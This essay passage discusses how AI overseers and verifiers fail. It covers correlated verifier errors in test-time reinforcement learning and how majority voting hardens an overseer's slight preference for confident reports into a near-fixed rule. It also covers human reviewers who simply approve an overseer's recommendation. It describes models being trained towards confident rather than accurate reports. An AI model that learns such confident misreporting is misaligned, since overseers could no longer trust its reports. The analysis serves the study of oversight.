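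A verifier may also make the same mistake on many responses. The calculation above treats each acceptance as independent, but if all the wrong responses give the same answer, a verifier that accepts one may accept them all. An external tool, such as a program that repeats a calculation, is less likely to share the model's mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools in this way to stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes in each round. He and colleagues also report early evidence that rewards based on checking an answer can sustain improvement without the usual collapse, if checking is easier than finding the answer.

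### From answers to dispositions

These experiments used questions with definite answers, mostly in mathematics. A model's mistake in multiplying two numbers may have little to do with its mistakes on other problems. An overseer's values are different because one disposition affects many judgements. An overseer that prefers confident reports, for example, could make a similar error whenever the most confident report is not the most accurate.

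Suppose an overseer compares pairs of reports, one more accurate and the other more confident, and prefers the confident one 60 per cent of the time. If it judges each pair 64 times, the majority verdict is for the confident report in about 95 per cent of pairs. Training on these verdicts would turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed rule. Using more varied reports would not cancel out the errors, because they would all push the model towards confidence. Wilson and colleagues' results on errors that follow a common rule make this plausible, although their experiments reversed rewards by length in mathematics and did not test values.

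A shared preference need not be so damaging. Wilson and colleagues also tested a reward model, a program trained to score answers, which tends to give higher scores to certain kinds of response, including confident ones. The adjustment it produced was still very similar to the one from true answers, at 0.98 out of 1. In their mathematics problems, the responses it scored highly were apparently right often enough to keep the two adjustments close. A preference does more harm the more often it conflicts with the standard people intend.

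People could supply trusted labels for such conflicts, but reviewers who are out of practice or have stopped paying attention could pass their mistakes on to the models. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of this feedback loop in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, if developers train models on such reviewers' responses. A reviewer who approves whatever an overseer recommends adds another vote for the existing consensus, but the training data records it as human judgement. To provide grounding, reviewers would have to reach a verdict before seeing the overseer's, or check some of the reports against what happened.
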